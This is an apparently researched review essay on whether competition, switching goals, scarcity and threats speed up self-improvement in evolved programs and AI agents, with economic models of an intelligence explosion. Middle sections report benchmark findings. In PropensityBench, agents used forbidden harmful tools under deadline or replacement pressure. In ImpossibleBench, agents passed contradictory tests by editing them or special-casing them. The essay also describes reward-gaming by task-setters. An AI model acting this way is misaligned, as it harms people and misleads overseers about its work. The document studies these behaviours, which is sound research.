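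Runs that started from different human warriors also produced warriors that increasingly did well and badly against the same opponents, although their code remained as different as before. The trend is weak and shows up only across many runs, but it suggests that competition can make the general behaviour of the programs it produces easier to foresee, even if nobody could guess their code. A simple statistical model given only a warrior's code could explain about 46% of the variation in generality.

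### Planting bugs and repairing them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model compete against itself in real code, and here training did change the model's weights. Their system, SSR, uses a single 32-billion-weight model in two roles.

As the bug-writer, the model explores a code repository and works out how to run its tests. It then breaks something, usually by deleting code or undoing an old change, and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the bug. As the solver, the model receives the broken code and the removed tests, and has to make all the tests pass. The original code passes them, so every accepted bug has a known solution. When a repair fails, SSR can use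 the resulting code as a new bug.

The solver earns 1 for a complete repair and loses 1 otherwise. If s is the share of eight attempts that succeed, the bug-writer earns

1 − 1.8s,

but it loses 0.8 if all or none succeed, and 1 if the bug fails the checks. One success in eight brings it 0.775, four bring 0.1, and seven cost it 0.575.

After 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues trained another copy for the same number of steps in the same repositories, using bug descriptions and tests that came from people, and it scored lower than SSR throughout training. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which SSR's training did not include, so the skill carried over at least to that format.

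The model improved less when it only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs than it did with full self-play, where the bug-writer kept changing. Giving the bug-writer the same reward for any valid bug, however easy or hard the solver found it, made almost no difference.

The second result counts against the claim about pressure, because the model improved about as much when the bug-writer gained nothing from defeating the solver. The model seems to have benefited from fresh problems written by an up-to-date model, and from the work of writing them, rather than from the conflict between the two roles. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the bug-writer much. The automatic checks already rule out impossible bugs, which may also explain why PAIRED needed the right reward and SSR did not.

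### How competition fails

Competition can produce cycles instead of progress. Suppose warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A system that only looks for something to beat the latest champion can move from B to A, then to C, and back to B, winning every round without improving. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these three-way cycles when each new warrior faced ten earlier champions instead of one. But as the pool of champions grows, each new one makes up a smaller share of it and changes the challenge less.

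Learning also stops when one side wins outright. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that could apply force to its joints. When they removed an initial limit on the adversary's strength, an adversary rewarded for the robot's failure pushed so hard that the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible. An adversary can also be too weak. *DUEL* (2026), which uses a contest to train models to reason about images, reports that tight restrictions on the task-setter made its tasks trivial, while looser ones kept the two sides' win rates close to equal.

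In principle, a task-setter can even earn a high reward by making learning impossible. Wei and colleagues point out that a bug-writer could plant a fault that occurs at random four times out of five and hide it so well that no solver could find it. The solver would then succeed about a fifth of the time whatever it did, which is close to the success rate that gives the bug-writer the most reward. They recommend making the task-setter work from varied real code and stopping its training before it finds such tricks.

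A subtler failure is to become good at only one thing. A task-setter rewarded for posing hard enough problems might keep asking for multiplications of longer and longer numbers, which would teach the solver nothing else. Training against one type of opponent can also make a model's skills too narrow. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a small language model learned a hiding game this way. When it played seeker, its average payoff started at −13.5 and reached 2.3. When it played hider, the payoff started at −14.4 and reached −1.2. Against a different opponent, GPT-5.4, its payoff was still 1.9 as seeker but only −14.7 as hider.

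Finally, the easiest way to win may be to exploit a fault in the simulator. Some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes. The seekers' box-riding was a similar exploit, inventive and useful in the game but impossible with a real box. Kumar and colleagues had to change their Core War simulator because the language model's warriors exploited edge cases, such as numbers that grew astronomically large.

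### An opponent, or just better practice?

The most direct test of competition found no benefit. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) reports training language models on legal problems with and without an adversary. An early comparison on 18 cases gave the competitive version an advantage of about 29%, which vanished with more data. Blinded judgments then split 28 to 29. The adversary might have been too weak, so a further trial updated it every round and gave both versions the same computing power. The judgments split 32 to 32. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results make a large one unlikely in this setting.

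*GPT-Red* (2026) reports the opposite for a different skill, resisting attacks. Models improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attackers kept learning too, while frozen attackers gave weaker results. Because the goal is to withstand an opponent, practicing against a better one directly trains the desired skill.

Some methods called self-play have no opponent that can keep improving. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses one in which a language model in effect learns to imitate a set of examples. The model's scores rose for about three rounds and then levelled off, as expected with a fixed target.

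Competition therefore looks productive when it gives the learner suitable new problems it would not otherwise get, and when something outside the contest, such as the rules of chess or a suite of tests, determines the winner. The two sides must stay close enough in strength for both to learn, and each must keep facing old and varied opponents as well as the newest one. If a fixed program can already generate new problems and adjust their difficulty, as in RLVE, an adversary may add little. Because a learner gets better at whatever wins the contest, competition is a safer way to teach chess or resistance to attack than to teach a skill that is hard to score.

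## Do scarcity, changing goals and threats speed up self-improvement?

Like an opponent, SICA's limits on money and time were stressors, but no copy ran without those limits, so researchers can't tell from its run whether scarcity helped. Simulated evolution allows cleaner comparisons because researchers can rerun it many times and change one condition.

### Goals that keep changing

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, compared simulated evolution towards a fixed goal with evolution towards goals that kept switching. Some runs evolved logic circuits from random designs. One goal required a four-input circuit to output 1 when exactly one of the first two inputs was 1 and exactly one of the last two was 1. Its partner goal changed the "and" to "or", so the two goals shared the same sub-problems and differed only in how they combined them. Kashtan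 compares such sub-problems to eating, escaping predators and reproducing, which an animal must manage in every environment (*Switching Goals*, Weizmann Institute of Science).

The populations with switching goals reached a perfect solution in fewer generations, even though selection favoured a different circuit half the time, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) defines the speed-up as the number of generations needed with a fixed goal divided by the number needed with switching. This ratio rose roughly as the fixed-goal time to the power 0.7. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large, so with switching it takes only about twice as long.

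When the goals shared no sub-problems, switching usually confused the search and rarely made it faster.

The 2009 paper explains the speed-up with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a system multiplies its two inputs by adjustable numbers, a and b, and adds the results. One goal is to output 1 for the inputs (1, 1), so a + b must equal 1. Infinitely many pairs work, including (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The other goal is to output 1 for the inputs (1, −1), so a − b must equal 1. Only the pair a = 1, b = 0 meets both goals.

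The model also includes a small penalty, ε(a² + b²), for large numbers. With a fixed goal, the system quickly finds a pair that works, then drifts towards the working pair with the smallest penalty at a rate of 2ε. If the goals alternate rapidly, the slowest rate is 2 + 2ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 2.02 instead of 0.02, about a hundred times faster. The hundredfold difference overstates the practical benefit, because the slow drift happens after the output is already right. Kashtan and colleagues liken this drift to the plateaus in harder problems, where long stretches of change bring no improvement.

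Switching helps in this model because each goal supplies information that the other lacks. The hardship of having to readapt contributes nothing.

Other researchers got mixed results. Xiao (2009), in *Testing the effect of varying environments on the speed of evolution*, found that evolution was faster with a fixed goal on one test problem, and that switching goals helped on a second problem only with one simple search method and only for some problem sizes. O'Neill, Nicolau and Brabazon (2011), in *Dynamic environments can speed up evolution with genetic programming*, evolved programs to match mathematical formulas and compared three kinds of changing goal. The advantage came from goals that became steadily more complex, which is more like a planned series of lessons than disruption.

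How long conditions last between changes also matters. ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* describes a 2025 simulation in which populations became better at evolving only if conditions held steady for long enough between switches, ideally for 30 generations. In AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025), the researcher Petak gives the example of a population exposed to alternating drought and rain. A long wet period might undo its adaptation to drought and leave it worse off than a population that has experienced only drought.

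Experience of related changes may still help a system adapt. *Facilitated Variation* reports that simulated organisms that evolved under switching goals also adapted better to new goals, provided these resembled the old ones. Experience of a different environment can hinder adaptation, as Asawa and colleagues saw in agents that kept outdated beliefs.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. A program that evolved one of nine logic functions could run faster, twice as fast for the easiest function and 32 times as fast for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and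 marks the positions where they match.

Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the first row, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Energy was scarce in every population, and every birth killed a neighbour. In populations rewarded only for EQU, this competition made programs copy themselves faster but never produced EQU.

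No particular simpler function was necessary, since at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them. The populations needed some series of useful steps, but many different series worked. Language models trained with GRPO face the same difficulty, because they learn nothing from a task if every attempt fails.

Strong pressure can also eliminate programs that would have improved after a temporary loss. In one population, a mutation that cut a program's fitness by more than half came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Only two individuals ever carried that harmful mutation, so slightly harsher conditions could easily have ended the line. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps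 weak versions in its archive because they may lead to better ones later.

### Do bacteria evolve faster under stress?

Some bacteria seem to offer a direct precedent for faster change under pressure. When stress damages their DNA, they produce repair enzymes that make many copying errors, so their mutation rate rises for a while. *What is mutation?* explains how this might help the bacteria, which get more mutations when a new trait could save them and avoid most of the harm the rest of the time. *Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells, and Stealth Targeting Antibiotic-Induced Evolution* reports that more than 80% of 787 natural strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* mutate more under stress in the laboratory. The ability varies with the strain's habitat, which suggests that natural selection has favoured it.

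Biologists disagree about why this increase in mutation evolved. The extra mutations could be useful in themselves, or a side effect of emergency repairs that keep the cell alive. *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability* supports the second explanation in one case, where an emergency repair system helped bacteria grow under a dose of antibiotic too low to kill them but did not help them evolve. The survey of natural strains can't show which explanation is right, because selection would preserve a life-saving enzyme even if all its errors were harmful.

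The kind of stress matters too. *The road not taken* (Agashe, 2017) describes an experiment in which shortages of phosphorus and carbon raised the total mutation rate of *E. coli*, while other shortages did not. Each shortage produced a different mix of mutations.

A program can also try bolder changes when it is failing, as AIDE² does with its rule for switching strategy. The extra variation helps only if the program's verifier can pick out the few good changes.

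### Agents under deadlines and threats

Most experiments that put language-model agents under stress use finished models, so the pressure is situational.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without permission). Each task came with a safe tool and a harmful one that would do the same job. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error that the model could not fix.

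The agent received up to 12 messages that raised the pressure, with up to 12 turns before the first message and after each one. Depending on the task, the messages announced a nearer deadline, growing financial losses, shrinking resources or the agent's likely replacement, promised it more power, or hinted that nobody was checking. The run ended if the agent used the harmful tool.

| Model | Used the harmful tool before any pressure | Used it by the end of the run |
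|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having more chances to use the harmful tool, because the right-hand column covers up to 13 rounds and the left-hand column only one. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the tool in each of 13 independent rounds, it would do so at some point in about 47% of runs, almost exactly the rate Sehwag and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, only half the measured rate. The calculation is crude because rounds in one conversation are not independent, but it shows why a comparison with 12 neutral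 reminders is needed.

Some evidence suggests that the messages themselves mattered. Some models committed over 90% of their violations immediately after receiving a message, and many agents cited the pressure when they explained their choice. But a neutral reminder might have had part of the same effect by prompting an agent that had given up to try again.

The experiment provides no evidence of new ability, because it was designed to exclude differences in ability. The harmful tool needed no input, so an agent only had to call it by name. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average rate of misuse from 46.9% to 64.2%, with the same warnings in place. When asked directly, the models said more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use it. A model's rate of misuse was almost uncorrelated with its general ability.

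### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks, which left more room to be inventive. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that was supposed to return 2 might pass the test only if it returned 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

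On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to anything. Some recorded how often the test had called a function, so that the function could return different answers for the same input.

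Zhong and colleagues varied the pressure to continue in two ways. Letting agents try again after a failed test raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It also raised the share of ordinary tasks they passed from 80% to 83%, most likely because they could see which tests had failed. Giving agents an explicit way to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

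The models had the same weights whether or not they were given the option to stop. GPT-5 evidently knew how to cheat in both cases but did so far less when it could stop, as we would expect if situational pressure drove the cheating. Some of the tricks may have surprised the researchers, but they combine ordinary programming techniques that a capable coding model already knows.

A simulation of survival can resemble evolution but lack the inherited differences that selection needs. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a grid on which agents run by models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 search for energy. Staying still uses 1 unit per step, moving uses 2 and reproducing uses 150, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Nobody tells the agents to survive. Scarcity can change what they do and how many remain, but if they all run on the same model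 with the same instructions, their descendants inherit nothing that would make them more capable.

### From behaviour under pressure to lasting ability

Memory could create such differences. Suppose an agent's safe tool fails just before a deadline, and the agent finishes the job with a forbidden one. If it records in its notes that the forbidden tool works, it may use that tool again next week, even without a deadline.

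Training could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a developer trains the next version of an agent on its successful work from 1,000 programming tasks, 100 of which have contradictory tests. At the average rates that Zhong and colleagues found with repeated attempts, the agent would pass 747 of the 900 sound tasks, and it would pass 38 of the faulty ones by cheating. About one in twenty of the training examples would then be a known cheat that had passed the verifier.

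Training on those examples would probably make the next version cheat more often without making it more skilled. Pressure could also improve skill if it led the agent to try an honest, useful method that it would otherwise rarely try. For example, an agent that is short of memory might process a large file piece by piece instead of loading it whole. If the result passes the tests, training makes the method more common, and the next version may use it well even when memory is plentiful.

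The studies by Sehwag and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues measured finished models and did not train them on the results, so neither tested this step. Other researchers have seen safety decline in agents that learn from experience, but we cannot infer from this whether pressure makes agents more capable. There seems to be no controlled test of the whole sequence, from stress to storage to later ability.

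Such a test would need four groups of identical self-improving agents. Two groups would work under a stressor, such as a tight budget or a threat of replacement, and two would do the same tasks without it. In each pair, one group would keep its notes, code changes or updated weights from round to round, and the other would start every round from scratch. All four groups would get the same number of attempts and the same total computing power. Whenever the stressed groups received threats, the unstressed groups would receive neutral messages.

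The researchers would then remove the stressor and give every agent new tasks, with hidden tests and a separate count of cheating. If pressure speeds up self-improvement, the stressed agents that kept their changes should solve more of these tasks without cheating than the unstressed agents that kept theirs. If they only cheated more, they would have learned a habit of cheating under pressure. If all the differences between the groups disappeared, the pressure would have affected the agents only while it lasted.

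Budgets and threats would need separate trials, because a budget restricts what an agent can do, while a threat is only text in its instructions. Each group would also need several runs, given how much SICA's scores varied from round to round. SICA's 15 rounds cost $7,000, so five runs of that length for each of the four groups would cost about $140,000 per stressor.

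## When would the gains feed on themselves?

A self-improving system's progress can slow even as it keeps getting better. Each improvement helps it find the next one, but also leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists have long modelled these two effects in ordinary research, and several groups have now applied their models to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues start with two quantities, algorithmic efficiency (A) and capability (C). A doubles when a model can be trained to the same standard with half the computing power. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. C is how good the trained models are, and it depends on A and on the computing power used in training.

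### The condition for acceleration

The model links these quantities with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose A rises by 1% while researchers and computing power stay fixed. The pace of improvement, meaning the amount that research adds to A each month, changes for two reasons.

Starting from better algorithms may help researchers, but fewer easy ideas remain. The net effect, s, is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithm quality, A, rises by 1 per cent. If s were 1, a fixed team could keep A growing at a steady percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, so steady growth has needed ever more researchers.

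AI adds a loop. Better algorithms raise capability by c per cent, and each extra 1% of capability raises the pace of improvement by d per cent, because AI systems do some of the research. Effects multiply along a loop, and separate loops add up, so the total elasticity is

E = s + c × d.

Since A has grown by 1%, the pace has to rise by more than 1% for the percentage growth rate to go up. That rate therefore rises if E is greater than 1, stays constant if E is exactly 1, giving exponential growth, and falls if E is less than 1. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that E is greater than 1.

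If s = 0.4, c = 2 and d = 0.4, then E is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. If AI systems were half as useful to researchers, d would be 0.2 and E would be 0.8. Progress would slow, even though the algorithms and the human researchers were the same.

### Doubling times

If E stays constant, the pace of improvement is proportional to A^E. After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, but improvement is 2^E times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.87 when E is 1.2 and about 1.15 when E is 0.8. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in each case.

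| Doubling | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |
| All ten together | 242 | 120 | 70 |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months if 0.87 is left unrounded, at which point A would be infinite.

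No real system would reach infinity. After 30 doublings, about 91 months in, A would be a billion times its starting value, and a training run that once took three months would take less than a hundredth of a second on the same chips. Long before then, either some step that nobody can shorten would take up most of the time or the algorithms would be close to the best possible, and E would fall. The date the formula gives for infinity is therefore meaningless, but the formula is useful for telling whether progress is speeding up now and for the next few doublings.

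### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Nobody can observe s or d directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearrange the condition into three factors that outsiders can at least try to estimate, and whose product must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both have been steady. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have leading companies' staff and their computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1.

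For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale using many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each doubling of training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling A brings the same rise. In the formula's units, this factor is 6.5.

The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

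There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises productivity. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Multiplying 1.09 by itself 16 times gives roughly 4, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the loop had about 60% of the strength required for the gains to feed on themselves.

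The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only human labour, which is one part of research. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by a factor of about 1.6, or only 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of the growth of A range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all AI software. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. But companies now use far more computing power to run AI researchers than they did when most of these estimates were made. Counting that computing power as research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold.

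Cunningham and colleagues also think the return is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

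So the calibration gives some reason to think the loop was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but much less reason to think so about the latest models. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, starts from a later point, when AI systems can do every task in AI research. It holds the amount of hardware fixed. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers.

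The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. If that number triples each time (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If it grows by only 50% each time (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With AI doing all the research, r is greater than 1 exactly when E is. Past data give a central estimate for r of 1.4 in image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 in computer chess. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and techniques applied after the main training, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware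 was growing throughout the period the data cover. These adjustments are judgments, and they are large enough to move an estimate of r from one side of 1 to the other.

Software can still improve quickly when the feedback loop is too weak to make growth accelerate. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. For the first few months, an outside observer might find that hard to tell from an explosion.

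### Human judgment

AI systems may take over most but not all research tasks, for example because they are poor at choosing which problems are worth working on. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI systems are.

But this ceiling rises as the human share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that growth can accelerate without full automation if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth comes from better software. If long tasks are as rare in research as they are in METR's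 tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Acceleration requires a return above 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate for the capability side is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. But picking a research direction may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder for a model than a week of programming. If judgment is the real obstacle, a measure based on task length could miss it. The distribution of task lengths also comes from 96 test tasks, not from a record of how researchers spend their days.

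### Compute for running AI researchers

With a fixed number of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same AI workforce over more work. Tadepalli's second condition is therefore that the compute needed to run AI systems falls fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The systems' efficiency at a fixed task has grown at a rate of about 0.92 a year, and the number of research staff at about 0.86 (both are continuous growth rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1.07, just above the required 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

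He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

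He asks whether present trends would eventually make the loop strong enough, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough now. His results can therefore look more favourable to acceleration than theirs, but both could be right.

Spending more on AI agents that do research may also bring diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train fastest. The agents found improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and a stronger model might level off later, but the result is still direct evidence that ten times as many AI researchers do not do ten times as much useful research.

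### Compute for experiments

Researchers find out which ideas work by training models, which also takes chips. A million AI researchers with enough chips for a hundred experiments would spend most of their time waiting. But careful thought might replace some of the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other in research. If they are good substitutes, acceleration needs only a plausible return to research. If they are complements, each of little use without the other, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as they accumulated. Whitfill and Wu doubt that ideas get easier to find, because if they did, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without help from AI.

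Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering parts of the period from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose and compute became cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that compute and labor are substitutes. But testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate from the same records was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that the two are perfect complements.

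The answers differ because compute became much cheaper but the largest models grew even faster, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

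Between these extremes, extra researchers might always help, but each one adds less than the last. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If compute is fixed and labour accounts for the other third, doubling the number of researchers multiplies total effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26%. This cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of their central estimates stays above 1.

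Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

The strength of this reply depends on what companies do with better algorithms. They can run more experiments on the same chips if they use the algorithms to repeat old experiments with less compute. But if they build more capable frontier models instead, and experiments have to grow with the models, the number they can run does not change. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much each group discovers. That would be better evidence than any of these estimates,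 although only a company with a lot of compute could run the test at frontier scale.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out acceleration on fixed compute, so the paper's forecasts are not evidence against such acceleration.

### Data and training compute

Some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it is. Removing junk from training text helps a great deal, but only once. If later gains need new data from the world, a faster search for algorithms will not produce them.

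But data for later stages of training may be easier to expand. Companies have only begun to learn how to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them. In 2025, though, Zeng and colleagues found that leading models could not write reliable environments for RLVE without human help. If that is still true, self-improvement depends on people even when AI does all the programming.

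A shortage of training compute could also limit the value of better algorithms, because many of the best discoveries seem to help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that companies which kept training larger models gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those training small models gained far less.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

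C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing. This would also undermine the calibration, which assumes that a doubling of A is worth as much as a doubling of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main analysis, and notes that progress on a fixed budget could otherwise depend heavily on how large the budget is.

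But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. Under a lasting limit on compute, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as many university researchers already do. We can't tell from past data how many such algorithms exist.

Training a new model takes time as well as chips, possibly months. Forethought points out that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. With a 30-fold gain, the company can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Training runs then get shorter with each generation, so training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent one.

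### Better at AI research, or better at everything?

The loop needs only the capability to improve AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability, and distinguish it from the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy. A model might keep getting better at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how well gains in A carry over to it. Suppose E is 1.2, so each 1% rise in A raises the growth rate of A by 0.2%. Suppose the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of A on broad capability by 0.3%. The growth rate of broad capability would then fall by 0.1% (0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1) with each 1% rise in A, so broad capability would grow more and more slowly even as algorithms improved faster and faster.

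We have reason to expect such a gap, because a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether a policy worked. Self-training has also gone furthest where a program can check the answers. Even a narrow acceleration would probably cover much of mathematics and software, a large area that includes some dangerous skills. It could also spread if a system that was good only at AI research discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, since those models might then pick up other skills quickly.

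Even within AI research, AI may improve some parts of the work and not others. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, training would still cost $50 million, half the original total. Some parts of the work also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Either limit would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve something else.

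### Where breadth and pressure would enter

None of these models has a variable for the breadth of a system's environment or for the pressure the system is under. Breadth fits most easily into data, which increases capability, and into the link between algorithms and broad capability. A company whose models are used in hospitals, law firms and factories collects experience that work on training code would not provide. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind, in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for data and compute. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms because someone has to sell the product and build the data centres.

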